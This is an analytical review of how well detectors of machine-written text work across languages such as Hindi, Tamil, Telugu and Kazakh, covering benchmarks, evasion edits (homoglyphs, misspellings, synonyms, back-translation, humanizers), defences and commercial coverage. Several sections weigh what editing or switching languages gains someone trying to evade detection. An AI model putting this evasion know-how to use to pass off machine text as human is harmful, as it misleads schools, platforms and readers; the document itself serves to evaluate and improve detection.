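IndicDetect, the benchmark by Devalla and colleagues, tests attacks in three languages missing from the larger benchmarks. For each language, it has 4,000 human texts, 12,000 machine texts and 12,000 edited machine texts, split evenly between academic writing, news, creative writing and film reviews. The researchers took four keywords from each human text and had a language model write a new text around them, so that the machine texts would not all start the same way.

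They used only human-written Tamil texts published before 2022 but mention no such limit for Hindi or Telugu, so some of the "human" texts in those two languages could be machine-written.

The seven attacks are back-translation through Chinese, deleted characters, extra spaces, extra paragraph breaks, alternative spellings, misspellings and synonyms. The last three use word lists made for each language. Five of the eight detectors are statistical, and the other three are fine-tuned from XLM-R (in two sizes) and Qwen 2.5, a larger language model. Each fine-tuned detector was trained on unedited texts in the language it was tested on.

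The table shows scores on unedited text and the average score across the seven attacks. LRR is a statistical detector that combines each word's probability with its rank among the scoring model's predictions.

| Detector and measure | Telugu | Tamil | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R (large), AUROC | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.99 |
| XLM-R (large), F1 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.96 → 0.61 |
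| XLM-R (base), F1 | 0.95 → 0.97 | 0.96 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.66 |
| Qwen 2.5, F1 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.96 → 0.89 | 0.99 → 0.60 |
| Binoculars, AUROC | 0.86 → 0.72 | 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.76 → 0.36 |
| Log-likelihood, AUROC | 0.85 → 0.75 | 0.80 → 0.61 | 0.76 → 0.49 |
| LRR, AUROC | 0.55 → 0.62 | 0.47 → 0.56 | 0.78 → 0.66 |
| LRR, F1 | 0.54 → 0.57 | 0.86 → 0.86 | 0.86 → 0.71 |

All three fine-tuned detectors did worst in Hindi. The large XLM-R's F1 averaged 0.61 there. The three word-list attacks lowered it to between 0.20 and 0.22, but it stayed between 0.82 and 0.96 under the other four.

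### A threshold that fails while the ranking survives

The large XLM-R could still tell human and AI text apart in Hindi under attack, with an AUROC of 0.994, but many of the edited texts now scored below its threshold.

How Devalla and colleagues chose the threshold may have contributed. They picked the one with the largest difference between true and false positive rates, apparently using only 20 human and 20 machine texts. If all the human texts in such a sample score below 0.3 and all the machine texts above 0.7, every threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 separates them perfectly, and the rule doesn't determine which one to use. If the program happens to pick 0.69, it misses an edited text that scores 0.6, even though that is far above the score of any human text in the sample.

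A lower threshold would recover much of the loss, but perhaps not enough for a school. The synonym attack left the large XLM-R with an AUROC of 0.977 in Hindi. If the scores of human and edited machine texts follow bell curves with the same spread, a threshold halfway between their averages would classify about 92% of each correctly. A threshold that flags only 1% of human texts would catch roughly 70% of the edited machine texts.

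F1 can also make a useless detector look robust. LRR had an F1 of 0.86 on Tamil both before and after the attacks, higher than the large XLM-R's 0.82 under attack. But its AUROC on unedited Tamil was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. LRR probably flagged nearly every text. The benchmark has three unedited machine texts for each human one, so a detector that flags every text gets an F1 of 0.86 on the machine class. An attack can lower that score only if it gets some texts past the detector.

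### Why was Hindi the hardest?

The larger drop in Hindi is more plausibly due to stronger edits than to a shortage of Hindi text, which is unlikely because Hindi has many more speakers than Telugu or Tamil. Binoculars and log-likelihood, which needed labelled texts only to set a threshold, also lost the most AUROC in Hindi. The word lists may have matched more words in Hindi than in the other languages.

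The quality of the edits is uncertain too. Devalla and colleagues say they manually reviewed most of their data, but they don't report whether readers would accept the edited texts. One of their "alternative spellings" of the Hindi word "विकास" ("development") is the Sanskrit form "विकासः". They also say they deleted each character with a probability of 50%, which would make a text unreadable. Yet the log-likelihood detector's AUROC on Telugu fell only from 0.85 to 0.83 under this attack, so they probably deleted far fewer characters.

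IndicDetect can't show whether attacks are more effective in unseen languages, because the fine-tuned detectors had seen all three languages in training. It does show that robustness can differ greatly between languages even when every detector has been trained on the language it is tested in.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

A clean test would compare two detectors on the same edited texts instead of one detector on texts in two languages. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a base model on Portuguese news and another on English news, using machine texts from the same generators for both. Both detectors would then score the same Portuguese news stories before and after editing, so the attack's strength, text quality, generator and domain would be the same for each. Native readers would still need to remove edited stories that had become unreadable or changed in meaning,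 since fooling a detector with those isn't useful.

The two detectors would also need to be equally accurate on unedited Portuguese. The Portuguese-trained one would probably be better at first, so the researchers could cut its training texts until the two had the same AUROC. They would then set both thresholds to give the same false positive rate on the same human-written Portuguese texts. If the edits still got more machine texts past the English-trained detector, the unseen language would be making the attack more effective. The researchers could repeat the test on English texts, which would be in an unseen language for the Portuguese-trained detector. They should also report results for homoglyphs and rewriting separately.

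The full results published by Macko and colleagues may be enough to check this roughly. Their Spanish-trained and Russian-trained XLM-R detectors performed almost equally well on unedited Spanish texts, with AUROCs of 0.986 and 0.983. Comparing how much performance each detector lost to each edit would be an easy first test.

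## Which defences close the gap, and by how much?

The easiest defences close the gap the most. In the Kazakh study, setting the threshold using local human texts removed most of the false accusations, and converting the script restored detection of texts in the Latin alphabet. Training a detector on edited texts works well against homoglyphs but barely helps against rewriting. Several newer detectors are meant to depend less on language, but the best-documented ones still need labelled texts in each language, and some published comparisons have serious weaknesses.

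### Training on edited texts

Adversarial training means training a detector on obfuscated texts as well as clean ones. Macko and colleagues tried this in 2024 by retraining their detectors for English, Spanish and Russian on equal amounts of unedited and edited text. They used either a single editing method or all eight that had passed their quality check. The table gives the average AUROC over these detectors on test texts in all 11 languages. The column headings after the first show which edited texts they added to the training data.

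| Texts tested | No edited texts | All eight methods | Back-translation | Chat-model paraphrase | Look-alikes | Word replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.937 | 0.914 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.932 |
| Back-translation | 0.907 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.902 | 0.891 | 0.895 |
| Chat-model paraphrase | 0.925 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.959 | 0.913 | 0.912 |
| Look-alikes | 0.858 | 0.976 | 0.822 | 0.818 | 0.990 | 0.945 |
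| Word replacement | 0.917 | 0.931 | 0.903 | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.963 |

Training on all eight methods raised the AUROC on look-alike text from 0.858 to 0.976 but lowered it on unedited text by about 2.5%. With that drop, the share of human-machine pairs that the detectors ranked wrongly rose from 6.3% to 8.6%, an increase of more than a third.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the two homoglyph methods. Without them, the average would have fallen slightly. Training on a single method can also make a detector worse against other edits. Detectors trained on back-translated or paraphrased text got better at recognizing those texts, but their AUROC on homoglyph text fell by more than 4%. Training on word replacement did improve detection of homoglyph text, perhaps because both edits put unlikely tokens into the text.

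Macko and colleagues edited only machine texts, in both training and testing, so the detectors were never given human text with look-alikes. After training on all eight methods, the detectors recognized machine text with look-alikes better than unedited machine text, most likely because they had learned to treat the look-alikes themselves as a sign of machine writing. In Kazakh, where about one human passage in 20 contains a stray Latin letter, such a detector could wrongly flag many people's writing as machine text.

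Ozaman used a safer design for Kazakh. It converted a quarter of the training passages to the Latin alphabet and added look-alike characters to a fifth, apparently altering human text as well as machine text. At the default threshold, the detector's false positive rate fell from 7.6% to 4.6%.

Character cleaning works about as well as adversarial training against homoglyphs and needs no retraining, so it is the only one of the two available to someone using a ready-made detector. Adversarial training would be more valuable if it helped against good paraphrases, which cleaning cannot undo. In this study, it helped only when the training texts came from the same kind of paraphraser, and fine-tuned detectors already handled those paraphrases well.

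### TASTE

*Learning From Dictionary* proposes a form of adversarial training aimed at both problems at once, poor accuracy in unseen languages and vulnerability to attack. The method is called TASTE and works in four steps:

1. An attacking program takes a training text and looks up some of its words in translation dictionaries. It swaps them for their translations, so that "The children went to school yesterday" might become "The children went to escuela yesterday". Mixing languages like this is known as code-switching.
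2. The detector trains on the mixed texts as well as the originals and has to label both correctly.
3. An extra term in the training objective pushes the detector towards features that texts share across languages.
4. The attacking program and the detector update together, so the attacks keep adapting as the detector improves.

The third step addresses the failure of a detector's learned weights to carry over to a new language. A common remedy in machine learning is to add a second classifier that predicts the language from the numbers the base model produces for a text, and to train the base model until those predictions fail. The features the detector then uses to recognize machine text can't depend much on the language. TASTE's "Language-Agnostic Adversarial Loss" has the same aim but may work differently in detail.

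The mixed texts probably help with the first problem too. A detector trained on English text with Spanish words in it has to rely less on particular English words. Its training data also includes some Spanish, so a test language that the dictionaries cover is only partly unseen.

Compared with eight other detectors, TASTE raised average F1 by 0.064 and lowered the average attack success rate by 3.8% across nine languages and eight types of attack. The F1 gain is useful but moderate. By comparison, when Macko and colleagues added Spanish and Russian to English training data in 2023, F1 on unseen languages rose by 0.19, although those detectors started from a much lower score.

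The gain against attacks is small. A drop of 3.8 percentage points would cut a hypothetical 30% attack success rate to 26.2%, and a relative drop of 3.8% would cut it to 28.9%, so most of the attacks that worked before would still work. The averages also don't show which languages benefit.

TASTE adds no overhead once the detector is trained, but it needs good dictionaries. A simple lookup would miss many words in languages such as Kazakh, where words take many endings.

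### Repairing a Kazakh detector one step at a time

Ozaman's study is more informative about trade-offs because it adds one fix at a time to the same detector, a fine-tuned mDeBERTa. The table shows the share of passages flagged after each step. "Familiar generators" are the four that supplied the training texts, and "Latin" means machine text converted to Kazakhstan's 2021 Latin alphabet.

| Detector after each fix | Human | Human, 50 words | Familiar generators | Machine, 50 words | KazLLM | Sherkala | Latin |
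|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 85.9% | 85.3% | – |
| + calibrated threshold | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 47.1% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| + script conversion | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 67.5% | 47.1% | 62.7% | 99.0% |
| + script variants in training | 0.8% | 5.6% | 99.7% | 95.7% | 48.2% | 68.0% | 99.7% |
| + length-matched training | 1.9% | 3.6% | 99.8% | 94.2% | 48.2% | 69.3% | 99.7% |
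| + separate thresholds by length | 1.9% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 67.3% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 99.2% |
| + second scorer | 0.9% | 1.0% | 85.2% | 41.1% | 57.6% | 65.3% | 85.2% |

The last row is the detector that Ozaman released. It uses Binoculars as a second scorer alongside mDeBERTa and flags a text if either score exceeds its own threshold. Ozaman added Binoculars because the two make different mistakes. Binoculars alone had caught 45% of the passages from Kazakh-built models that mDeBERTa missed.

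Two detectors that each flag 1% of human texts can together flag up to 2%, so combining them requires stricter thresholds for both to keep the total at 1%. The stricter thresholds reduced detection of familiar generators from 98.7% to 85.2%. Of 160 passages by the Kazakh-built models, however, the combination caught 27 that mDeBERTa alone had missed and missed 14 that mDeBERTa had caught. Ozaman describes this net gain of 13 passages as consistent but not established (p = 0.06).

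On these figures, most users would do better with the detector that stops after script conversion. It flags about as many human texts as the released detector (0.8% against 0.9%) and catches far more text from familiar generators and more 50-word machine excerpts. The released detector is better only on the Kazakh-built models, where it catches 61.3% of passages instead of 54.4%. It would catch more machine text overall only if about two thirds of that text came from such models. According to traffic data that Ozaman cites, ChatGPT and Gemini account for about 94% of chatbot use in Kazakhstan.

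The simpler detector's false positive rate is somewhat less certain, with a 95% interval of 0.1% to 3.7% instead of 0.4% to 2.7%. Results also vary a lot between training runs. With script variants in the training data, single runs caught from 32% to nearly 100% of text from familiar generators at the calibrated threshold. Ozaman therefore averaged three runs for every result, and anyone who uses the same training method should do so too.

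The published rates for the released detector are probably somewhat optimistic, because Ozaman developed the fixes and chose the final combination after seeing results on the test data. On a separate development set, used to set thresholds but not to train any detector, the released detector flagged 1.5% of human passages and 2.3% of 50-word human excerpts, and caught 89.0% of text from familiar generators. These rates are less biased, but they are less precise because the set contains only 391 human and 249 machine passages.

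The repaired detector still flags some groups of writers more often than others. It flagged 3.3% of human passages without digits, compared with 0.5% of those with digits. It also flagged 9.0% of human passages that a chatbot had polished.

Training on text from the two Kazakh-built models was an unreliable way to close the remaining gap. In the plain detector, it raised detection to 76.5% for KazLLM and 80.0% for Sherkala. With script variants in the training data, the rates were only 57.6% and 65.3%. With length matching and separate thresholds as well, they fell to 41.2% and 44.0%, and detection of familiar generators dropped to 64.8%. According to Ozaman, these models write short texts that resemble human Kazakh, so small changes in training move the detector's decision boundary a long way.

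### Shuffling sentences

Other researchers have looked for signs of machine writing that don't depend on the language. Luminol-AIDetect, by La Cava and Tagarelli, assumes that language models connect each sentence closely to the one before, so shuffling the text should disturb machine writing more than human writing. The detector measures perplexity before and after shuffling and computes the sum, difference and ratio of the two values. It then checks whether each result is more typical of the human or the machine texts in a reference collection, and classifies the text by majority vote.

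With a reference collection of English news, the detector had an average miss rate of 8.7% on news in 18 languages, compared with 82% for Binoculars and 58% for Fast-DetectGPT. It also flagged almost no human texts. Its miss rate was much higher in some languages, at 51% in Slovenian and 21% to 22% in Slovak and Hungarian.

There are two reasons to doubt these figures. La Cava and Tagarelli searched for the best settings on the evaluation tasks themselves. They also chose one group of settings for the fewest false positives and another for the fewest misses, and the two published error rates appear to come from different groups. Choosing settings separately for each error can make both rates look low, but a user has to pick one setting and accept both of its error rates.

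Second, the detector may be measuring paragraph breaks. It shuffles the sentences within each paragraph, but if a paragraph has only one sentence, it shuffles the words instead, producing nonsense. In the English news collection, each reference machine text had about ten paragraphs of little more than one sentence, while each human article was stored as a single paragraph of about 19 sentences. Shuffling therefore scrambled the words of the machine texts but only the sentence order of the human ones. Across all generators, the average perplexity of machine news rose from 4.4 to 66, while that of human news rose from 13 to 17.

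Scientific abstracts are a useful check because nearly all the reference machine texts had one paragraph, like the human ones. The ratio of perplexities did not differ significantly between the human and machine abstracts (rank test, p = 0.71). The detector still worked fairly well on abstracts, but it probably relied on the perplexities themselves, as older detectors do.

Formatting would also explain why the detector performs so well against some attacks, since changing letters leaves the paragraphs intact. On English texts with homoglyphs, it missed 0.6% of machine texts, compared with 98% for both Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT. It missed more when the attack used synonyms (32%) or paraphrasing (19%). La Cava and Tagarelli tested attacks only in English. Removing all paragraph breaks from both human and machine texts before scoring would show how much of the method's success depends on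 the writing. Someone trying to evade detection could remove the breaks just as easily.

### Translating there and back

TRIDENT, by Agrahari and colleagues, uses back-translation to detect machine text instead of hiding it. A chat model translates a Hindi text into English and back, and an embedding model converts both Hindi versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. If the two lists are similar enough, the detector labels the original as machine text. The reasoning is that a language model makes few changes to text already in a language model's style, but rewrites human text towards that style.

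SHAKTI, the Hindi benchmark that comes with TRIDENT, contains about a million texts: 83,900 written by people, 503,400 written by eight language models and 419,500 edited machine texts. On the unedited texts, a fine-tuned XLM-R was 76% to 80% accurate, while TRIDENT's simplest version was 84% to 89% accurate.

That baseline is suspiciously weak. In Devalla and colleagues' Hindi benchmark, fine-tuned versions of XLM-R ranked unedited texts almost perfectly. SHAKTI should be easier still, because its human texts average 29 words and its machine texts average between 115 and 773, depending on the model. A fine-tuned detector would normally learn to use that difference. The difference in length may also help TRIDENT, since a small change can shift the overall meaning of a single sentence more than that of a long article.

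The paper also contradicts itself about the central signal. Most passages report that machine text stays more similar to the original after back-translation than human text does, but two report the opposite.

The attack tests used a detector trained and calibrated only on unedited text:

| Edit to the Hindi text | Accuracy of TRIDENT's simplest version |
|---|---|
| Rewriting by a language model | 88% |
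| Homoglyphs | 80% |
| Extra spaces | 76% |
| Synonyms | 72% |
| Misspellings | 52% |

Rewriting does little harm to detection, perhaps because the rewritten text is still in a language model's style. Misspellings do the most harm, possibly because the translating model corrects them. The back-translated text then differs from the original, which makes the detector more likely to classify it as human-written. There are no results for the same attacks on XLM-R, so it is unclear which of the two detectors is more robust.

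TRIDENT also depends on the language. The researchers used labelled texts to choose a separate threshold for each language, from 0.69 for Russian to 0.875 for Hindi. With the Hindi threshold, the detector would label many machine-written Russian texts as human. Accuracy was about 90% in Urdu, Arabic, Korean and Bulgarian but 77% in Russian. Replacing GPT-3.5 with Gemma 3 as the translator lowered accuracy in Arabic from 91% to 77%.

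### Comparing a text with rewritten versions

Kumar, Agrahari and Singh (2026), in *Learning Transformation-Induced Representational Differences for Multilingual AI-Generated Text Detection*, extend this idea from one change to five. A chat model back-translates the text, paraphrases it, replaces words with synonyms, makes it more formal and adds small errors. Their first detector, M-TRUST, feeds the original and all five versions into XLM-R as one long input. Their second, RED, converts each version into its own list of numbers and measures how far it lies from the original:

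dᵢ = ‖s − bᵢ‖

Here s is the list for the original and bᵢ is the list for the i-th version. RED is trained to make these distances small for machine text and large for human text, and to label the texts correctly.

With GPT-3.5 as the rewriting model, RED was 94% to 98% accurate on the four genres of SHAKTI, and M-TRUST was 88% to 91% accurate. RED was also 90% to 95% accurate in eight languages of another collection, including Urdu, Russian and Chinese. But the researchers trained the detectors on each dataset before testing them on it, so these results show that the method works in many languages if labelled texts are available, but don't show whether it helps in a language it wasn't trained on.

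The XLM-R baseline is again a problem. For Hindi question answering, the paper reports an accuracy of 82%, with F1 scores of 0.64 on human text and 0.72 on machine text. These figures cannot all be correct, because accuracy cannot exceed the higher of the two F1 scores. The size of RED's advantage over ordinary fine-tuning is therefore unknown.

Kumar and colleagues also tested both detectors with different models. The detectors did almost as well on text from generators missing from the training data. With a different rewriting model, however, RED's accuracy fell from 99% to 87%, and to 84% when the generator was also new. M-TRUST's accuracy fell from 98% to 89% and 86% in the same two tests. A detector that depends on a company's chat model could therefore break if the company updates or withdraws that model. Each check also takes five calls to the model, which in a school may mean sending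 a student's essay to an outside company.

In *READER*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write a short explanation before giving its verdict. They first trained it to imitate about 20,000 explanations by GPT-5, keeping only those that led to the right answer, and then had it practice on 77,000 texts for which it received only the correct label.

READER was 95.3% accurate on the main test set, which is in English. Its baselines are stronger than TRIDENT's. Su and colleagues gave the other 15 detectors the best possible thresholds for the test data, and the strongest reached 92.0% with a separate threshold for each type of text. They also tested READER across languages and under attack, and report that it often keeps its usual accuracy on unfamiliar data. READER's explanations may help a teacher question a verdict, but they need caution because READER also writes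 them for its wrong verdicts, which are about one in 20 on the main test set.

### Translating a text into English first

The best-tested detectors were built for English, but translating a student's Czech or Slovak essay into English to use them makes a false accusation more likely. An AI-text detector looks mainly at how a text is worded, and the wording of the translation comes from the translation program, which is itself a language model. Like a chatbot, it usually picks probable words, so an unusual Slovak phrase tends to come out as a common English one.

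Ozaman's Kazakh benchmark shows how large this effect can be, though for translation into Kazakh. It includes Russian web texts from before 2022, translated by language models or a translation program. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, mDeBERTa flagged 7.9% of the translations and 1.7% of human-written Kazakh web texts, while Binoculars flagged 8.2% and 0.9%. Fast-DetectGPT flagged only 0.3% of the translations, but it missed about 90% of machine text. The rates for English could be higher or lower, depending on the translator and the detector.

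A user could choose a new threshold on translated human texts, which would bring the false positive rate back down. The cost is that the detector would miss more machine text. Suppose that human scores average 0 and machine scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that translation raises the human average to 1 without changing the machine average:

| | Human texts flagged | Machine texts caught |
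|---|---|---|
| Original texts, threshold 2.33 | 1% | 75% |
| Translated texts, same threshold | 9% | 75% |
| Translated texts, new threshold 3.33 | 1% | 37% |

With the new threshold, the detector wrongly flags human writers no more often than it did before translation, but it catches half as much of the machine text. Translation makes human and machine texts more alike, and changing the threshold can't undo that. If a language has a good multilingual base model and a few hundred human texts of known origin, it is safer to calibrate a detector on the original language.

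## What does the language gap mean for people who evade detectors and people who rely on them?

Someone who publishes machine text in a language that detectors don't cover has little reason to edit it to avoid detection. In a well-covered language, editing can help, but it takes effort and may make the text worse. Schools, publishers and platforms can't tell from a detector's advertised accuracy how well it works in a particular language, and independent tests cover few languages.

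### Which languages commercial detectors cover

When Ozaman checked in October 2026, Turnitin's detector supported seven languages, and four other vendors (GPTZero, Copyleaks, Originality.ai and Pangram) did not list Kazakh. The vendors' own pages are consistent with this. Turnitin supports English, Spanish, Japanese, Modern Arabic, Dutch, German and Turkish, and produces no report for a paper in any other language. GPTZero lists 24 languages, as does Pangram's *Multilingual AI Detector*, and Copyleaks' *AI Detection Supported Languages* gives a total of 30.

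Much of this coverage is new. Turnitin's release notes, *AI writing detection model*, show that it added Spanish in September 2024 and Japanese in April 2025. Turnitin (2026) announced Arabic on August 18, so Dutch, German and Turkish must have followed within the next eight weeks. Turnitin built separate models for Spanish and Japanese, and at launch it had trained the Spanish one to detect only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Its English detector now covers 33 language models, but none released after March 2026.

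Detectors may also support a language only partly. Turnitin checks for AI paraphrasing and humanizers only in English, and Copyleaks explains its verdicts in only six of its 30 languages. In Taiwan, Yuan Ze University offers instructors Turnitin's AI checks in English, Spanish and Japanese (*Turnitin AI Writing Detection Launched*). Turnitin still doesn't support Chinese, so instructors there can't use it to check Chinese essays for AI writing.

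At the other extreme, the sponsored article *AI Content Search Module by StrikePlagiarism.com* advertises detection in over 100 languages. A school can't tell from that number how often the detector is wrong in any of those languages.

### Independent tests outside English

Three tests of Pangram outside English gave quite different results:

| Who ran the test | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|
| Pangram, seven languages | 99.6% to 100% |
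| GPTZero, a competitor, over 20 languages | 93.8% |
| Visokay and colleagues, non-English benchmark | 70.8% |

The middle figure comes from Thomas's *What is the best AI detector for multilingual detection?*, an article on GPTZero's own site. Only the last figure is independent. It comes from Visokay and colleagues, who ran Pangram 4 on a benchmark whose machine texts came from models of about 2023. They name four of the benchmark's languages (Chinese, German, Russian and Italian), all of which Pangram supports. They don't name the rest, so unsupported languages may account for some of the misses. Almost all of Pangram's errors were misses. It flagged only two of 20,100 pre-2022 web pages in many languages.

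Originality.ai had the opposite weakness in Arabic. Almohaimeed and colleagues tested it on 800 articles, half of them human-written. It classified 96% of the articles correctly but wrongly flagged 8% of the human ones. Those false positives account for all of its errors, so it must have caught essentially every machine article. Thomas reports nearly the same results across many languages, where it caught 98.0% of machine texts and flagged 8.2% of human texts. Both tests appear to predate the company's current detector.

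Al Ali and colleagues found that the commercial detector Plagramme did considerably better on Czech text than the detectors they had trained. It was weakest on text from Llama models, which suggests that its developers hadn't trained it on Llama output.

### What editing gains an evader

Ozaman's Kazakh results show how much the benefit of editing text to evade detection depends on the detector. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, English-trained detectors caught at most 1.3% of machine texts. A Kazakh-trained detector caught 99.0%. A look-alike character attack lowered that to 63.3%, but cleaning the characters fully reversed the drop.

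The table applies these rates to 1,000 machine texts. It uses a hypothetical damage rate, in which editing makes 10% of the texts unusable whether or not a detector catches them. The first column also assumes that the edit evades the detector every time.

| | English-trained detector | Kazakh-trained detector | Kazakh-trained, letters restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected without editing | 987 | 10 | 10 |
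| Undetected after editing | 1,000 | 367 | 10 |
| Undetected and still usable | 900 | 330 | 9 |
| Change due to editing | −87 | +320 | −1 |

Even a method that always evades the English-trained detector leaves the evader worse off unless it ruins fewer than 1.3% of the texts. Editing helps a lot against the Kazakh-trained detector, but only until the detector's operator starts cleaning the characters.

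Even well-trained detectors miss some unedited machine text. In an English test by the research group Epoch AI, Pangram and GPTZero missed about 10% of machine passages written in the style of particular authors.

How well humanizers work also depends on the detector. *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max* (Gillham, 2026) reports that GPTZero caught 36% of 420 humanized texts, Pangram 83% and Originality.ai's best detector 92%. Originality.ai tested its own product, so the comparison isn't neutral. But if the differences are roughly right, an evader who doesn't know which detector the reader will use can't predict whether a humanizer will work.

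### Choosing the language of publication

A student usually has to write in the language of the course, but someone who fills websites with machine text can choose the language, and switching languages with a language model takes almost no extra work.

Suppose a platform removes every text its detector flags. If 10% of machine texts survive in English and 99% survive in Kazakh, publishing in Kazakh earns more than publishing in English only if the Kazakh audience is worth more than about a tenth as much as the English one (0.10 / 0.99). For many advertisers, the Kazakh audience wouldn't be worth that much. Readers may also notice machine text that a detector misses. In Ozaman's final audit of 48 Kazakh machine passages, seven read like translations and two were broken.

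A propagandist who wants to influence voters in a particular country has to write in a language they read, and can't simply pick the one that detectors handle worst. The language gap matters here mainly because it makes some countries easier to target. Macko and Kopal warn that the focus on English leaves speakers of some languages unprotected against disinformation, spam and fraud.

Machine text on the web shows no sign of moving to languages with weak detection. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 32.8% of English-only pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, compared with 17.0% of pages without English. This comparison is weak evidence about evaders, since most people who publish web pages probably aren't trying to avoid a detector.

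### Measuring machine text in disinformation

*Beyond Speculation* (Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) looked for machine text in social media posts that professional fact-checkers had examined. It trained two multilingual detectors on different data and counted a post as machine text only if one detector was completely certain and the other didn't completely rule it out.

The share rose from 0.93% in 2021 to 1.85% in 2023. It was highest in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%). In Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, it was over 10% in French and about 4.7% in English, but under 0.5% in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic.

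The rise over time is more convincing than the figure for any single year. On labelled social media posts, the method caught 50% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 1.08% of human ones. At that false-positive rate, posts written entirely by people would produce a higher figure than the one for 2021. If all the flags in 2021 were false and the method caught half of the machine texts in 2023, the true share of machine texts in 2023 was about 1.9%.

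If machine texts make up only 2% of real posts, the error rates on labelled social media posts imply that about 49% of flagged posts are machine text. The researchers argue that the share is at least 93%, the lowest precision on any of their labelled benchmarks, but machine texts made up half or more of every benchmark, which raises precision.

Comparisons between languages are even less certain. In Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, one of the detectors had flagged more than 10% of human texts in labelled data, so the researchers ignored its high-confidence results in those languages. This avoids false positives but also makes the method miss more AI text, which may explain part of the low figure for Arabic, though not those for Hebrew and Hindi. A 10% limit is also loose for comparing shares below 5%. The detectors could have somewhat higher false positive rates in Polish and French and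 still meet the limit, and this difference alone might put those languages at the top.

The size of this bias is easy to calculate. If a share π of texts is machine-written, a detector with true positive rate t and false positive rate f flags

πt + (1 − π)f

of all texts. The table uses error rates that Visokay and colleagues measured for a free version of Pangram and assumes that 20% of pages in each group are machine text. The 1% in the last row is the rate at which they set the threshold, not a measurement on web pages.

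| Pages | True positive rate | False positive rate | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 72.5% | 4.5% | 18.1% |
| English and another language | 72.5% | 28.5% | 37.3% |
| No English | 36.3% | 1% | 8.1% |

Someone who just counted detector flags would conclude that bilingual pages contain over four times as much machine text as pages without English, even though both contain the same share.

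Visokay and colleagues correct for such errors, but outside English they use a single true positive rate, 36.3%, for all languages. They treat this as a minimum, and a higher rate would mean even less machine text outside English. However, 55.5% of the non-English pages are in languages for which they had no labelled texts. If the detector's average true positive rate outside English were about 19%, the same flags would imply as much machine text there as in English.

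### What institutions should require

Turnitin declines to process papers in languages it doesn't support, and Pangram automatically checks whether it supports a text's language. If there is no score, the reader knows that nobody has checked the text, whereas a low score from a detector untested in that language looks like evidence that a person wrote it. Withholding scores leaves machine text in those languages unchecked, so a school that relies on detection in English needs another way to assess work in, say, Kazakh.

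Gillham reports that Originality.ai's best detector has an F1 of about 0.93 over 30 languages, on texts chosen to be difficult. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, that score could mean that the detector catches every machine text but flags 15% of human texts, or that it flags no human texts but misses 13% of machine texts. The difference would matter a great deal to a school, which would learn more from error rates for each language at a fixed false positive rate.

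The vendor should also state how many human texts it tested in each language. Showing with 95% confidence that a false positive rate is below 1% takes about 300 human texts with no false flags, because a detector with a rate of exactly 1% would flag none of them only 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). GPTZero flagged no human texts in Thomas's comparison of vendors, but the sample had only about 110 texts per language. If half were human, the true rate in any one language could still be as high as 5%. GPTZero's full benchmark is about 15 times as large, so it is more informative.

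Visokay and colleagues set the free Pangram detector's threshold to flag 1% of human benchmark texts. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones. The false positives clustered within websites, so page templates may have triggered them. A school could run a similar test on essays its students submitted before ChatGPT's release. Ozaman recommends using test essays that match the genre and length of the texts to be checked.

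A publisher should test translations separately. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) points out that Pangram's documentation for version 4.1 puts AI translations outside the detector's scope. A novelist who writes in Kazakh and uses a chatbot to translate the story into English could therefore get a high AI score for their own work.

A detector's flag alone shouldn't be grounds for punishment. Turnitin itself says instructors shouldn't use its percentage as the sole basis for action. Bilkent University's *Turnitin AI Writing Detection feature*, a guide for staff in Türkiye, describes the output as probabilistic and not conclusive. HKU Libraries' *AI Writing Detection* advises instructors in Hong Kong not to treat it as direct evidence of misconduct.

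A detector's flag can have serious consequences even without a formal finding. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denied using AI, and the review had reached no conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case.

Another detector might have given a different result. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on 1,000 English articles. GPTZero classed 108 of the 500 articles that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated as human.

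Requiring two unrelated detectors to agree before flagging a text can protect human writers. On 1.77 million English pages from before 2022, Visokay and colleagues found that the false positives of the free Pangram detector and Binoculars were almost independent, and the two agreed in flagging only 0.3% of the pages. But Binoculars caught 15% of non-English machine text, so this rule would miss most machine text in other languages.

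### Using a detector to decide what to read first

The strongest argument for using an imperfect detector is that nobody can read everything closely. In the earlier example of 1,000 Kazakh submissions, 50 of them machine-written, the best version of Binoculars flagged 37 texts, of which 29 were machine-written. A teacher who picked 37 at random would find about two machine-written texts. On a platform looking for spam, a false flag may take up only a few minutes of a moderator's time, so even a detector with a fairly high error rate can be worth using.

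The detector still has to rank texts reasonably well in the language. In the same example, Fakespot's flags were barely better than a random pick. TMR tends to score human texts above machine texts, so reading its highest-scoring texts first would be worse than picking texts at random.

Human review also doesn't remove all the errors. Ozaman cites a study in which people judged Kazakh passages from GPT-4o and Wikipedia with about 80% accuracy. A teacher who judged the 37 flagged texts equally well, ignoring the detector's verdict, would confirm about 23 of the 29 machine texts and wrongly accuse one or two of the eight honest writers. A teacher who trusts the flag would do worse. Drafts, notes and a conversation about the essay are better evidence than a second reading, because they don't depend on how the text sounds.

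A platform that handles several languages should rank texts by detector score within each language instead of in one list. If a detector gives higher scores to everything in one language, moderators using a single list will mostly review posts by speakers of that language, however little machine text they post.
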